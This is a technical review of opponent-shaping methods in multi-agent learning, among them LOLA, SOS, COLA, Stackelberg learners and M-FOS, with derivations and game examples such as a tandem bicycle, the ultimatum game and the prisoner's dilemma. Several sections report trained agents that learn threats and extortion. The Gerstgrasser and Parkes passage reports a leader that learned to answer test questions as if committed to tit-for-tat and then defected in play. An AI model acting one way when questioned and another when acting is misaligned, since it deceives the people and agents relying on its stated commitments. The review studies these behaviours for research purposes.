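Learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA) lets a gradient learner act somewhat like a leader by accounting for the opponent's predicted next update in each of its own. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, designed it for agents that pursue only their own reward. They found that in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents mostly learn to copy each other's last move and so cooperate, whereas naive learners defect. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) closely reproduced the payoffs. In some other games, however, LOLA leaves both agents worse off than naive learning does.

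### Deriving the update

Write θ and φ for the two agents' parameters, V(θ, φ) for the LOLA agent's expected reward, and W(θ, φ) for its opponent's. If the opponent is a naive learner, its next parameters will be

φ′ = φ + η · ∂W/∂φ

where η is the look-ahead rate, the step size that the LOLA agent assumes its opponent will use. It can differ from the opponent's real learning rate. A naive learner takes a step that increases V(θ, φ). A LOLA agent takes a step that increases V(θ, φ′), its reward after the opponent's assumed update.

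A change in θ affects V(θ, φ′) directly, and it also affects φ′, because the opponent's gradient depends on θ. For small η and one parameter per agent, the LOLA gradient is approximately

∂V/∂θ + η · (∂W/∂φ) · (∂²V/∂θ∂φ) + η · (∂V/∂φ) · (∂²W/∂θ∂φ).

The three parts are the naive term, the anticipation term and the shaping term. The naive term is the ordinary gradient. The anticipation term corrects it for the opponent's next move. In this term, ∂W/∂φ is the direction the opponent is about to move, and ∂²V/∂θ∂φ describes how that move changes the agent's own gradient. With only the naive and anticipation terms, the agent adapts to its opponent slightly in advance.

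The shaping term is meant to influence how the opponent adapts. In this term, ∂V/∂φ measures how much the agent benefits from a change in the opponent's parameters, and ∂²W/∂θ∂φ measures how the agent's own parameters affect the opponent's gradient. If raising θ would make the opponent's next step benefit the agent, the shaping term pushes θ up, even if that lowers the agent's immediate return.

Foerster and colleagues dropped the anticipation term because they wanted to study influence on the opponent's learning, and left its effects to future work. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) restored the term. Hutter differentiates V(θ, φ′) exactly, without either approximation. The name LOLA therefore covers three rules, which are nearly the same when η is small but can differ greatly when it is large.

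All three treat the agent as a Stackelberg leader whose follower takes one gradient step instead of playing a best response. Letcher and colleagues point out that this timing is wrong when both agents update at once, because the opponent computes its step from the agent's current parameters and can't respond to the new ones until the following update.

LOLA also requires the agent to know the opponent's reward function, parameters and learning rule, although Foerster and colleagues show that the agent can estimate the parameters from the opponent's observed actions. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) adds that LOLA relies on second derivatives, which are noisy when estimated from sampled play, and that it considers only the immediate effect on the opponent's next update. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the idea beyond parameters, treating LOLA as one case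 of differentiating through any opponent state that changes smoothly with experience, such as the opponent's beliefs.

### Two riders on a tandem

Letcher and colleagues constructed a small game in which LOLA goes wrong. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite directions and pedal with forces x and y, where a negative number means pedaling backward. Their payoffs are

V = −(x + y)² + 2x and W = −(x + y)² + 2y.

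Each rider likes to pedal forward, but the bicycle moves smoothly only if the forces cancel. Let s = x + y. The total payoff is 2s − 2s², which peaks at ½ when s = ½. (Hutter writes the total as −2(s − ½)² + ⅛, but expanding the square shows that the constant should be ½.)

Both riders have the same naive gradient, 2 − 2s, so naive learners stop at s = 1 with a total payoff of 0. Since x and y always change by equal amounts, the riders' starting positions determine how they split that total. If one rider instead commits to a fixed x, a naive partner settles at y = 1 − x and the committed rider gets 2x − 1, which grows without limit as x does.

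For two LOLA riders, the anticipation term is −4η(1 − s) and the shaping term is 4ηs. At s = 1, where naive learners would stop, the naive and anticipation terms are zero but the shaping term is 4η. The shaping term makes each rider pedal harder, because a naive partner would respond by easing off.

The exact version of LOLA shows how large the error becomes. Rider A assumes that B's next step will change the sum from s to s′ = (1 − 2η)s + 2η. On this assumption, one more unit of force from A raises the sum by only 1 − 2η, since B will absorb the rest. Pedaling forward therefore appears less costly than it is. A's gradient is 2 − 2(1 − 2η)s′, and B's is the same. Setting it to zero gives

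s = (1 − 2η + 4η²)/(1 − 2η)².

The riders settle at s = 1.31 with a total payoff of −0.82 when η = 0.1, and at s = 3 with a total payoff of −12 when η = 0.25. As η approaches ½, s grows without limit.

Letcher and colleagues call this behavior "arrogant". Each agent pushes forward to make the other comply, and its update does not account for the other doing the same. In their 300 simulated runs with the three-term rule and η = 0.1, each LOLA rider lost an average of 4/9, as the three-term formula predicts.

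Against a naive partner, the assumption behind the push is roughly correct, and the push benefits the rider who makes it. Suppose both riders learn at a rate of 0.1 and only A uses exact LOLA, with η = 0.1. The sum of their forces settles near 1.12, but every update still raises A's force by about 0.024 and lowers B's by the same amount, which moves about 0.05 points from B to A.

The look-ahead rate matters in the same way when both riders use LOLA. If A's rate is 0.1 and B's is 0.05, A keeps advancing and B keeps retreating, because A's gradient is larger at any sum of 1 or more. Each rider therefore gains by having the higher rate, but raising both rates lowers the total payoff. This has the structure of a commitment race, except that the agents' designers choose the look-ahead rates and training doesn't change them.

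### A threat in the gradient

An agent trained with LOLA can also learn to resist an unfair demand. In the $10 ultimatum game described earlier, where a fair offer is $5 and an unfair one is $2, a naive responder learns to accept unfair offers more and more often.

Let f be the probability of a fair offer and a the probability that the responder accepts an unfair one. Hutter represents each probability by its log-odds, so that a gradient step changes it most near one half and hardly at all near 0 or 1. Suppose that f and a are both one half and η = 1. The terms of the responder's LOLA gradient are then:

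| Term | Value | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.25 | raises it |
| Anticipation | −0.03 | lowers it |
| Shaping | −0.50 | lowers it |
| Sum | −0.28 | lowers it |

The shaping term is negative because a lower acceptance rate makes unfair offers less profitable, so the proposer takes a larger next step toward fairness. This responder earns $4 more from a fair offer than from an unfair one that it accepts half the time. It therefore learns to reject $2 offers more often to change what the proposer learns, even though both sides lose money when it rejects. This behavior is a threat in the full sense, and it arises from the responder's own reward and an assumption about how the proposer learns.

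The threat depends on that assumption. At this point in the game, the three terms cancel when η is about 0.47, and below that the responder learns to accept more. Hutter mapped the gradients at η = 1 across all combinations of the two probabilities, and the LOLA responder lowers its acceptance in some regions.

The outcome also depends on the proposer's initial policy. A proposer that almost always makes unfair offers barely changes its log-odds policy in response to a threat, so the shaping term is very small. With η = 1 and only a tenth of offers fair, the LOLA responder learns to accept more whatever its current acceptance rate. An agent that hardly reacts is not worth threatening, as with Littman and Stone's memoryless learner. A proposer that becomes unfair early enough can therefore get even a LOLA responder to accept its unfair offers.

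A later method, Advantage Alignment, makes this kind of reciprocity explicit and doesn't need second derivatives. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) restates its formula, which Duque and colleagues derived in 2025. An action's advantage is how much better it is for an agent than that agent's average in the same situation. If Aₜ and Bₜ are the advantages of the current actions for the agent and its opponent, the method replaces Aₜ in the usual policy gradient with

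Aₜ + βγ · (Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ Aₖ) · Bₜ

where the sum runs over earlier rounds k, γ discounts rewards over time, and β sets the strength of shaping. If the episode has gone well for the agent so far, the sum is positive and training favors actions that help the opponent. If it has gone badly, training favors actions that harm the opponent.

### Scaling down the shaping term

Dropping the shaping term from LOLA's update gives LookAhead, a rule that Zhang and Lesser published in 2010, before LOLA. LookAhead doesn't overshoot in the tandem game, because its gradient there is (1 − 2η)(2 − 2s), which is zero at s = 1. But LookAhead agents mostly defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, so dropping the term also removes LOLA's cooperation.

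Letcher and colleagues' Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) keeps the LookAhead gradient and multiplies the shaping term by a factor p between 0 and 1. At each step, it sets p to the smaller of two limits. The first prevents the shaping term from canceling more than a fixed share of the LookAhead step. The second applies near a fixed point, where every agent's naive gradient is zero. Once the gradients are small, it caps p at their squared length, so shaping fades as the agents approach the fixed point.

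In the tandem game at s = 1.2 and η = 0.1, the LookAhead gradient is −0.32 and the shaping term is 0.48, so LOLA moves each rider forward, further from s = 1. If SOS lets shaping cancel at most half of the LookAhead step, as in the published experiments, then p = 1/3. The SOS gradient is then −0.16, and the riders move back toward s = 1.

Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS converges to stable fixed points if it starts close enough to one and the learning rate is small enough. They call a fixed point stable if a small displacement never creates gradients that push the agents further in the same direction. The proof covers only isolated fixed points, so it doesn't apply to the tandem game, which has a line of them, but the limit on cancellation is still enough to bring the riders back to that line. SOS agents averaged a loss of 0 over 300 runs of the game. The Cooperative AI Foundation's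 article on later shaping methods, *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, described SOS as the only shaping method so far that is guaranteed to preserve stable fixed points in arbitrary differentiable games.

The rule behind this guarantee stops the two riders from pushing too hard, but it also stops the responder in the ultimatum game from learning to threaten rejection. The responder's LookAhead gradient always points toward acceptance, since $2 is better than nothing whatever the proposer does next. Because the responder has only one parameter, its SOS gradient must have the same sign, so it never learns the threat. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, each agent has five parameters, and shaping can act on some of them without reversing the overall direction, so SOS agents still learn to copy each other's moves.

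SOS also inherits LookAhead's errors. In the tandem game, the factor 1 − 2η turns negative once η exceeds ½, and the LookAhead gradient then points away from s = 1 because its forecast of the partner's step is too large. Hutter found a related failure in chicken, where the approximate form of SOS can lead both players to go straight when look-ahead rates are high. Hutter also found that LOLA agents exploit SOS agents in the tandem game, which gives a principal a reason to prefer LOLA even though it is less stable.

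Even when SOS works, it only returns the riders to the naive total of 0, below the best possible total of ½. Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games*, change the agents' objectives as well. Each agent adds c times the other's payoff to its own, then applies the SOS update. If both riders used c = 1, they would settle at s = ½ and get the best total. If only one did, it would keep easing off while the selfish rider pedaled harder. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile agent can exploit goodwill, so their method adjusts c during training based on how the opponent responds.

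### Making the two agents' assumptions agree

SOS still assumes a naive opponent, which is false when both agents are shapers. Earlier researchers suspected that this false assumption caused the arrogance. Foerster and colleagues had already described a possible remedy, higher-order LOLA. A second-order agent assumes that its opponent uses ordinary LOLA, a third-order agent assumes a second-order opponent, and so on. In their prisoner's dilemma test, switching to second-order LOLA did not improve an agent's results against a LOLA agent.

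Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, asked what happens if the sequence continues forever. They call two update rules consistent if each is the correct LOLA step given the other. Writing F for the change in θ and G for the change in φ, this means

F = η · ∂/∂θ V(θ, φ + G) and G = η · ∂/∂φ W(θ + F, φ)

for all values of the parameters. If the higher-order updates and their derivatives settle down as the order increases, the limit is consistent. In the tandem game with η = 0.1, a measure of inconsistency falls from 0.08 for LOLA to 0.000002 at sixth order. But with η = 1 the sequence diverges. At s = 1, the update is 0 for a naive learner, 4 for LOLA, 12 at second order and 28 at third.

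Consistent LOLA (COLA) avoids the sequence by training two neural networks to output F and G, minimizing the mismatch in the two equations. The agents then use these networks to update their policies. COLA needs only second derivatives, and it converged in the tandem game at look-ahead rates where LOLA and SOS diverged. In the ultimatum game, every method that Willi and colleagues tested ended at the unfair split at a look-ahead rate of 0.2, and only COLA consistently reached the fair split at a rate of 5. COLA still requires full access to the opponent's payoffs and parameters, and its assumption about the opponent is correct only if the opponent uses the matching rule.

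Consistency doesn't remove the arrogance, however. With η = 1, Willi and colleagues give two consistent rules for the tandem game, which change each rider's force by −2(s + 1) and −½(s − 2) respectively. A consistent update that preserved the stable fixed points would be zero at s = 1. The first formula gives −4 and the second gives ½, so neither preserves any of them. They also prove that no linear consistent rule for this game preserves more than one stable fixed point, whatever the look-ahead rate. Nonlinear rules might preserve more, but the trained COLA networks also moved away from the stable fixed points.

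Solving the equations for other look-ahead rates shows how much consistency helps. Under one of the two linear solutions, the riders come to rest at s = (1 + √(1 + 8η))/2, where their total payoff is −4η. The table compares this payoff with those under the other rules when both riders use the same rule.

| Rule | s at η = 0.1 | Total payoff | s at η = 0.25 | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning or SOS | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
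| LOLA without anticipation | 1.25 | −0.63 | 2 | −4 |
| LOLA with all three terms | 1.33 | −0.89 | no limit | no limit |
| Exact LOLA | 1.31 | −0.82 | 3 | −12 |
| Consistent LOLA | 1.17 | −0.40 | 1.37 | −1 |

Correcting the agents' assumptions about each other removes about half of the loss at η = 0.1 and most of it at η = 0.25. Mutual misprediction therefore causes only part of the loss. Willi and colleagues regard the remaining arrogance as a fundamental open problem for opponent shaping.

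The timing error that Letcher and colleagues identified probably explains much of the rest. In the consistency equations, F still includes the effect of θ on G, so each agent chooses its step as if the other's simultaneous step would respond to it. Both agents therefore still act as leaders, even when they are consistent and agree about each other's updates.

Schäfer and Anandkumar's competitive gradient descent (2019) supports this explanation. They believed that its series expansion reproduced higher-order LOLA, but Willi and colleagues proved that it reproduces higher-order LookAhead, in which neither agent relies on influencing the other. Competitive gradient descent preserves s = 1 in the tandem game, and its agents defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

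## Experiments that assign one agent the leader's role

In the tandem game, two LOLA agents both lose because each acts as the leader. Experimenters can prevent this by deciding in advance which agent leads, or by adding a stage in which commitments bind only if everyone accepts them. These experiments usually have a practical aim, such as finding tax rules that still work after taxpayers adapt to them. They also measure how much the leader's role is worth and show what a learner has to experience before it can discover a useful commitment.

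### Two nested loops

Stackelberg learning runs one training process inside another:

1. The outer loop sets the leader's policy and holds it fixed.
2. The inner loop trains the follower against that policy until the follower can't improve any further.
3. The leader plays the trained follower, and the program records the leader's reward.
4. The outer loop changes the leader's policy in a direction that should raise this reward, and the process starts again.

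Unlike a naive learner's score, the leader's already includes the follower's adaptation.

In smooth games, the outer loop can calculate its step directly. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, have the leader follow the total derivative of its reward, which counts the follower's response as well as the direct effect. In the notation used for LOLA, with one parameter per agent, this is

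dV/dθ = ∂V/∂θ + r · ∂V/∂φ, where r = −(∂²W/∂θ∂φ) / (∂²W/∂φ²).

Here r is the rate at which the follower's best response changes with θ. The formula for r holds because a best-responding follower's own gradient, ∂W/∂φ, is zero and must stay zero as θ changes. The second term of the total derivative is LOLA's shaping term, with η replaced by a step long enough to take the follower to its new best response.

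For example, suppose that two firms produce x and y units at no cost and sell them at a price of 12 − x − y. Two naive learners settle at 4 units each and earn 16 each. If the first firm leads, the follower's best response is 6 − x/2, so it cuts half a unit for every unit that the leader adds. At 4 units each, the leader's naive gradient is zero, but its total derivative, which includes the follower's response, is 2, so it expands. It stops at 6 units, with the follower at 3. The leader then earns 18 and the follower 9, which is 2 more and 7 less than they earn as naive learners. If both firms produced 6 units, the price would fall to zero and neither would earn anything.

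Fiez and colleagues tested their rule on a duopoly game and a location game, and the leader did better in both than it would have under simultaneous play. The leader has to learn more slowly than the follower, because its formula assumes that the follower has already responded. They proved that in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the rule can settle only at Stackelberg equilibria. For other games, their guarantee covers only agents that start near a stable equilibrium.

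A leader that learns from samples also has to estimate how the follower will respond, and a small error can lead to a large loss. Suppose a leader's action earns it 10 if the follower replies Left and 0 if the follower replies Right, and the follower gets 1.01 from Left and 1 from Right. An error of 0.02 in the follower's estimated payoffs can change the leader's forecast from 10 to 0. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, where a reply that lowers the follower's payoff by 0.01 raises the leader's by only 0.01. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games* that most statistical results for zero-sum games therefore don't carry over, and they derive bounds for learning in the general case.

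### The Good Shepherd

The inner loop can stop before the follower has finished learning. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, trained a fixed policy to do well over the whole course of its opponent's learning. They call the leader a mechanism and the followers participants. In their repeated two-player games, a participant starts from a random memory-one policy and takes 50 gradient steps against the mechanism. The mechanism's score is its total return over those steps. The outer loop updates the mechanism 10,000 times.

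The experiments used two kinds of outer loop. One differentiates through all 50 of the participant's updates, which requires access to how the participant learns. The other is an evolutionary strategy, which doesn't need that access. It tests 256 randomly altered copies of the mechanism and shifts the mechanism toward those that earned more.

Balaguer and colleagues tested the mechanism on 12 symmetric two-player games, including chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. For comparison, they paired the same kind of learner with fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move (tit-for-tat), and with a LOLA agent. The mechanism matched the best of these in 11 games and clearly beat all of them in the prisoner's dilemma. A policy could beat tit-for-tat there either by extorting participants or by getting them to cooperate sooner. The researchers plotted only the mechanism's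 return, which doesn't distinguish between the two.

In a second game, the leader's interests coincide with the group's. Four participants with unequal endowments choose what fraction to put in a common pool, which grows by a factor of 1.6. The leader is a mechanism that decides how to divide the pool, and its reward is the participants' average welfare. Under an equal division, a participant gets back only 0.4 for each unit it contributes, so it does best to contribute nothing. The trained mechanism produced higher welfare than dividing the pool equally, at random, or in proportion to contributions, whether contributions were measured in absolute terms or as a share of each participant's endowment.

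Dividing the pool in proportion to absolute contributions already makes full contribution the best choice, because each unit contributed returns 1.6. But a participant with an endowment of 0.3 has a gradient of only 0.18. At the experiment's learning rate, its contribution rises by about 18 percentage points over the ten updates, so it may end far from full contribution. The trained mechanism's advantage over this rule must therefore come from making participants learn faster.

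The trained mechanism also did better than the alternatives with human players. Balaguer and colleagues ran the game with 236 groups of four people, who played ten rounds for real money. They had to discard 39 percent of the responses, which were random moves made in place of people who had dropped out.

If a leader is scored while its follower is still learning, a slow follower can change which commitment looks best. Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2022), in *Oracles & Followers*, showed this with two diners who each prefer a different restaurant but would rather eat together than apart. Eating at the leader's favorite gives the leader 2 and the follower 1, eating at the follower's favorite gives the leader 1 and the follower 2, and eating apart gives both 0. The researchers reduced the follower's payoff at the leader's favorite, so that the follower was slow to learn to go there. A leader that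 earned rewards during this delay no longer reliably learned to insist on its favorite. When eating apart also carried a penalty for the leader, it consistently learned to go to the follower's favorite.

### Learning to punish a follower that always complies

Some commitments work by threatening a response that the leader never has to carry out, and a reinforcement learner may have no way to discover them. Gerstgrasser and Parkes proved this with a variant of the prisoner's dilemma. The follower's payoffs are the usual ones, but the leader's are:

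| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| Leader cooperates | 0 | −2 |
| Leader defects | −1 | −3 |

The leader always loses a point by defecting, so defecting in response to the follower's defection is a threat in the full sense. The leader's best policy is still tit-for-tat, because the follower then cooperates throughout and the leader gets 0 in every round.

Suppose the follower switches to its best response at once, whatever policy the leader adopts. If the leader plays tit-for-tat, the follower never defects, so the leader never has to punish. If the leader plays anything else, the follower always defects. Cooperating after a defection then earns the leader −2, and defecting earns it −3. All of the leader's experience of punishing is therefore bad, so it learns to forgive, and the follower exploits it. The proof covers basic Q-learning and policy-gradient methods,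 whatever their settings.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes' remedy is to let the leader experience the follower's adaptation. Each training episode begins with questions to the leader, such as what it would do after a defection, and the follower bases its policy on the answers before the game starts. The leader receives no reward for the answers, but an answer of "defect" is now followed by a whole episode of cooperation, so training reinforces it. When the researchers hid the questions from the leader's training data, the leader failed to learn a sensible policy at any learning rate they tried. An evolutionary strategy succeeded without the questions because it scores whole policies and doesn't need to attribute reward to individual actions.

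This result shows that condition (b), that training finds and rewards unresponsive behavior, can be hard to satisfy. In a game like this one, once an agent's opponents have given in, the agent gets no signal that they did so because it was ready to punish them.

The follower in these experiments adapts within an episode. Gerstgrasser and Parkes first trained it against random leader policies, with each leader's answers as an extra input, until it could respond well to any of them. They then froze the follower and trained the leader with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm. On the same 12 games as the Good Shepherd, the leader reached or came very close to the theoretical optimum after about 50,000 steps of play. Balaguer and colleagues reported 1.28 billion steps for their evolutionary version. An earlier method that trains a Q-learning follower from scratch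 inside each episode had not reached the optimum in most of the games after 2 million steps.

Whether the leader's optimal commitment helps or hurts the follower depends on the game. In the paper's version of chicken, a leader that always goes straight gets 0 a round and leaves the follower with −2, while in the mixed equilibrium each would get −1.5. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a leader that commits to tit-for-tat raises both players' payoffs from −2 to −1.

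### What the leader's role is worth, and what it rests on

Gerstgrasser and Parkes also trained agents on two versions of a bargaining game, one with the seller as leader and one with the buyer as leader. They modified *Space Invaders*, an arcade game about shooting aliens, so that a player can fire only if it has a bullet. One player receives up to five bullets per episode and may sell them to the other. The seller earns 0.1 for each alien it hits and the buyer earns 1, so both gain from trade at any price in between. Prices could be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

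In both versions, the leader learned its best strategy. A leading seller asks for almost everything a bullet is worth to the buyer, and a leading buyer refuses to pay much more than it is worth to the seller. If the buyer hits an alien with nearly every shot, the results per bullet are:

| Leader | Price | Seller gets | Buyer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 0.75 | 0.75 | just under 0.25 |
| Buyer | 0.25 | 0.25 | just under 0.75 |

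Changing the leader moves half a point per bullet from one side to the other, about half of the total value of the trade. Each side would therefore have a strong reason to compete for the role, but neither agent could, because the researchers decided who led by choosing which agent to train and freeze as the follower. The experiment meets condition (a), that unresponsiveness benefits an agent whose opponent adapts, but it can't test whether two agents would compete to lead.

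The designated leader can lose its advantage if the follower remembers what it learned in earlier episodes. In the restaurant game, the leader learned to insist on its favorite restaurant, earning 2 points, as long as the follower started each episode with a blank Q-table, the record of its reward estimates. When Gerstgrasser and Parkes kept the old table, which might save training time, the pair could settle on the follower's favorite, and the leader got only 1 point. A follower that has already learned to go to its own favorite keeps going there, and the leader earns more in the short run by joining it. The follower's learned habit can then act as the commitment.

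The leader also has to play the way it did when the follower was learning about it. Gerstgrasser and Parkes gave one leader an extra input that told it whether it was answering questions or playing the prisoner's dilemma. The leader learned to answer as if it would play tit-for-tat, which led the follower to cooperate, and then to defect in every round. This earned it more than honest commitment would have, because the follower believed in a commitment that didn't exist. A network with memory could learn to tell questions from play without the extra input, so an agent's answers under test may not show what it has committed to.

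### Commitments that need everyone's consent

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, gave no agent the leader's role. At each step of their Markov commitment games, every agent proposes an action for itself. After seeing all the proposals, each agent accepts or declines the joint plan. If everyone accepts, the environment carries out the proposed actions. If anyone declines, no proposal is binding and each agent chooses its action independently.

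This kind of commitment differs from Schelling's, which one side can impose on the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, a proposal to cooperate binds an agent only if the other agent accepts the plan too. Mutual cooperation therefore becomes a Nash equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one.

Zhu and colleagues' training method, differentiable commitment learning (DCL), gives each agent separate policies for proposing agreements, accepting them, and acting without one. An agent adjusts its proposals partly by calculating how they change the probability that others will accept. This calculation can use the other agents' actual policies or estimates based on their behavior. An optional penalty discourages plans that would leave any agent worse off than it would be without an agreement, so agents trained with it are not purely selfish in what they propose.

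The comparison methods were independent PPO learners, agents that could agree to transfer rewards, and agents with a mediator trained to raise the total reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, DCL agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation, for a total reward of −2. Agents with an unconstrained mediator came second. The independent learners and the agents with transfers ended in mutual defection, for −4. The DCL agents still learned to defect whenever there was no agreement, so their cooperation depended entirely on the binding stage. They also learned to decline any plan in which they would cooperate while the other defected, so an agent would gain nothing by always proposing to defect.

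DCL also did better than the other methods in two longer games. In one, two agents move along a row of four squares. Each gains one point for every square it has advanced and loses two for every square the other has advanced. DCL agents learned not to advance, which gives both zero. In the other game, each agent can give up 1 point so that the other gets 2, but any single step that helps one agent hurts the other. Agents that could commit to several steps at once learned to take turns, which earns each of them half a point per step on average.

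In all of these games, each agent has a dominant action when there is no agreement, so the outcome of failed talks is not in dispute. It would be in chicken, where neither driver has a dominant action. If failed talks led to the mixed equilibrium, worth 2 points each in this report's version, both drivers would accept a plan to swerve, for 3 each. If failed talks led to A going straight and B swerving, A would decline that plan, because it would already be getting 4. With consent required, the drivers would still compete, but over what each does without an agreement. DCL might not teach an agent to exploit this, because it trains the policy for acting without an agreement only on steps where no agreement was reached, and its gradient omits that policy's effect on which plans others will accept.

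Proposals can also be a way of holding out, and a fourth game suggests that the agents learned this. Each agent decides whether to contribute to a public good. The contributions grow by a factor of 1.5, and everyone shares the result. With 2, 3, 5 or 10 agents, using the optional penalty, DCL agents accepted the joint plan more than 99 percent of the time. If each contribution is one unit and the shares are equal, it is simple to calculate how few contributors a plan can have while still leaving every one of them better off than with no agreement:

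| Agents | Fewest contributors | Resulting total reward | Total that Zhu and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.491 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.989 |
| 10 | 7 | 3.5 | 3.659 |

If everyone contributed, five agents would earn 2.5 in total and ten would earn 5. The reported totals are much closer to those of the smallest acceptable group. With five agents, four would contribute and get 0.2 each, while the fifth would offer nothing and get 1.2. Every agent would like to be the fifth, but if two hold out, the other three do better by declining, and everyone gets nothing. This resembles the game of chicken, and the high rate of agreement suggests that training usually settled which agents gave way without a deadlock. Zhu and colleagues did not give any agent a head start or a different learning rate, so their results don't show whether an agent could secure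 the free ride by holding out first.

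## Experiments with one shaper and one ordinary learner

The leader in the Good Shepherd experiments played one fixed policy while its follower learned. A shaper that can change its policy during that time can influence its opponent in many more ways. In four sets of experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, researchers trained such a shaper on its total reward over a long stretch of a naive learner's training. They did not program it to extort or punish. In the main result of each set, the shaper got far more than an equal share of the reward, and the naive learner got less than it would have from mutual defection.

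### A game in which each move is a policy

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, treat the opponent's learning as a game in its own right, the meta-game. Their method, M-FOS, works as follows:

1. Each step of the meta-game is a whole episode of the underlying game.
2. The state is the pair of policies that the two players used in the last episode.
3. The shaper's action is the policy it will use in the next episode, and its reward is what it earns in that episode.
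4. The opponent updates its own policy between episodes in its usual way.

Each lifetime lasts 100 episodes, after which a new opponent with a random policy replaces the old one. In the prisoner's dilemma, each policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, so the shaper can be a small neural network that takes in ten numbers and outputs five.

The opponent's learning is part of how the meta-game responds to the shaper's actions, so an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can train the shaper to earn as much as possible over the lifetime. Unlike LOLA, M-FOS doesn't need to assume a learning rule for the opponent or compute second derivatives, and it can accept a loss in one episode to gain more in later ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, it observes the opponent's exact policy.

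### Extortion, and a cycle that pays better

In Lu and colleagues' version of the game, each player scores −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scores 0 and a lone cooperator scores −3. Two naive learners averaged −1.98 each. The researchers trained M-FOS separately against each kind of opponent, once with PPO and once with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to the best network found so far. The table gives both players' average scores per round, with M-FOS's score first.

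| Opponent | M-FOS trained with PPO | M-FOS trained with a genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.745, −1.69 |
| LOLA | −1.03, −1.02 | −0.73, −2.09 |
| Naive learner with a pre-trained starting policy | −0.84, −1.52 | −0.67, −1.86 |

Against the naive learner, M-FOS first plays tit-for-tat, which makes the learner more cooperative. Once the learner cooperates often enough, M-FOS alternates between a policy that resembles extortion and one that defects. The learner's cooperation rises and falls in response.

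Any player can guarantee itself at least −2 by always defecting, so no fixed policy can hold a best responder below that score. The naive learner falls below it because each of its updates responds to the policy M-FOS just played. Suppose the learner always cooperates, and M-FOS's extortion-like policy cooperates in three rounds out of four. The learner then gets −1.5 and M-FOS gets −0.75. If M-FOS defects throughout the next episode, the learner gets −3 and M-FOS gets 0. The learner's gradient now points toward defecting, but by the time it takes a step, M-FOS has returned to the policy that rewards cooperation. If the step was small, the learner averages about −2.25 over the two episodes and M-FOS about −0.375. The real M-FOS does a little worse because it first has to get the learner to cooperate, and the learner's cooperation drops during the cycle.

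To check this explanation, Lu and colleagues removed the delay by training M-FOS against an opponent that was given M-FOS's next policy in advance and took a thousand gradient steps toward the best response. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, and its policy came close to the extortion strategies that Press and Dyson had derived. If this opponent cooperated in every round, M-FOS cooperated in 71 percent of them and the opponent averaged −1.58. M-FOS's gain over mutual defection would then be 1.29, about three times the opponent's 0.42. Without the delay, training thus found extortion instead of the more profitable cycle it had found against an opponent that lagged behind.

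The result against LOLA is less robust, because whether M-FOS learned to exploit LOLA depended on the training algorithm. Lu and colleagues' headline score of −0.73 came from the genetic algorithm, while the PPO version, with the same game and reward, ended close to mutual cooperation. PPO wasn't simply a weaker method, since it did better than the genetic algorithm against the naive learner.

The third opponent in the table started with a policy that earlier training had tuned for a full run of learning alongside other naive learners. This policy was usually close to tit-for-tat, but M-FOS still exploited the opponent. A conditional policy offers little protection if the agent's learning rule then changes it in whatever direction currently increases reward.

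*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* replicates the basic finding. In two training runs against naive learners with the original payoffs, M-FOS scored about −0.48 both times, and the learners scored about −2.17.

### Pressure from a changing policy

A Stackelberg leader gains by committing to a fixed strategy, but M-FOS keeps changing its policy. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, one player wins a point if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A best responder can beat any predictable policy, so the most a committed player can secure is 0. M-FOS averaged 0.20 a round against a naive learner by repeatedly changing its policy before the learner caught up. Some of what shapers gain therefore comes from adapting faster than the opponent rather than from commitment.

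*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* directly tests how much a shaper's changes of policy matter in the prisoner's dilemma. Its method, DUOS (discovered update rule for opponent shaping), trains a neural network to act as a learning rule. After each episode of 20 rounds, the network receives data on five situations: the opening round and each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. For each situation, the data include how often it arose, how often the opponent then cooperated, and what the agent earned. The network then outputs a change to the agent's log-odds of cooperating in each situation. DUOS has access to its own payoffs but not to the opponent's policy, payoffs or learning rule.

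The researchers trained the rule over lifetimes of 100 episodes. They added random noise to its updates and reinforced the updates that led to higher rewards later. The rule played 40 percent of these lifetimes against naive learners, 40 percent against copies of itself, and the rest against opponents that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. Its objective was its own average reward, or the pair's average when it played a copy. In later stages, the researchers added opponents trained to do well against it. They then froze the rule and tested it on new naive learners.

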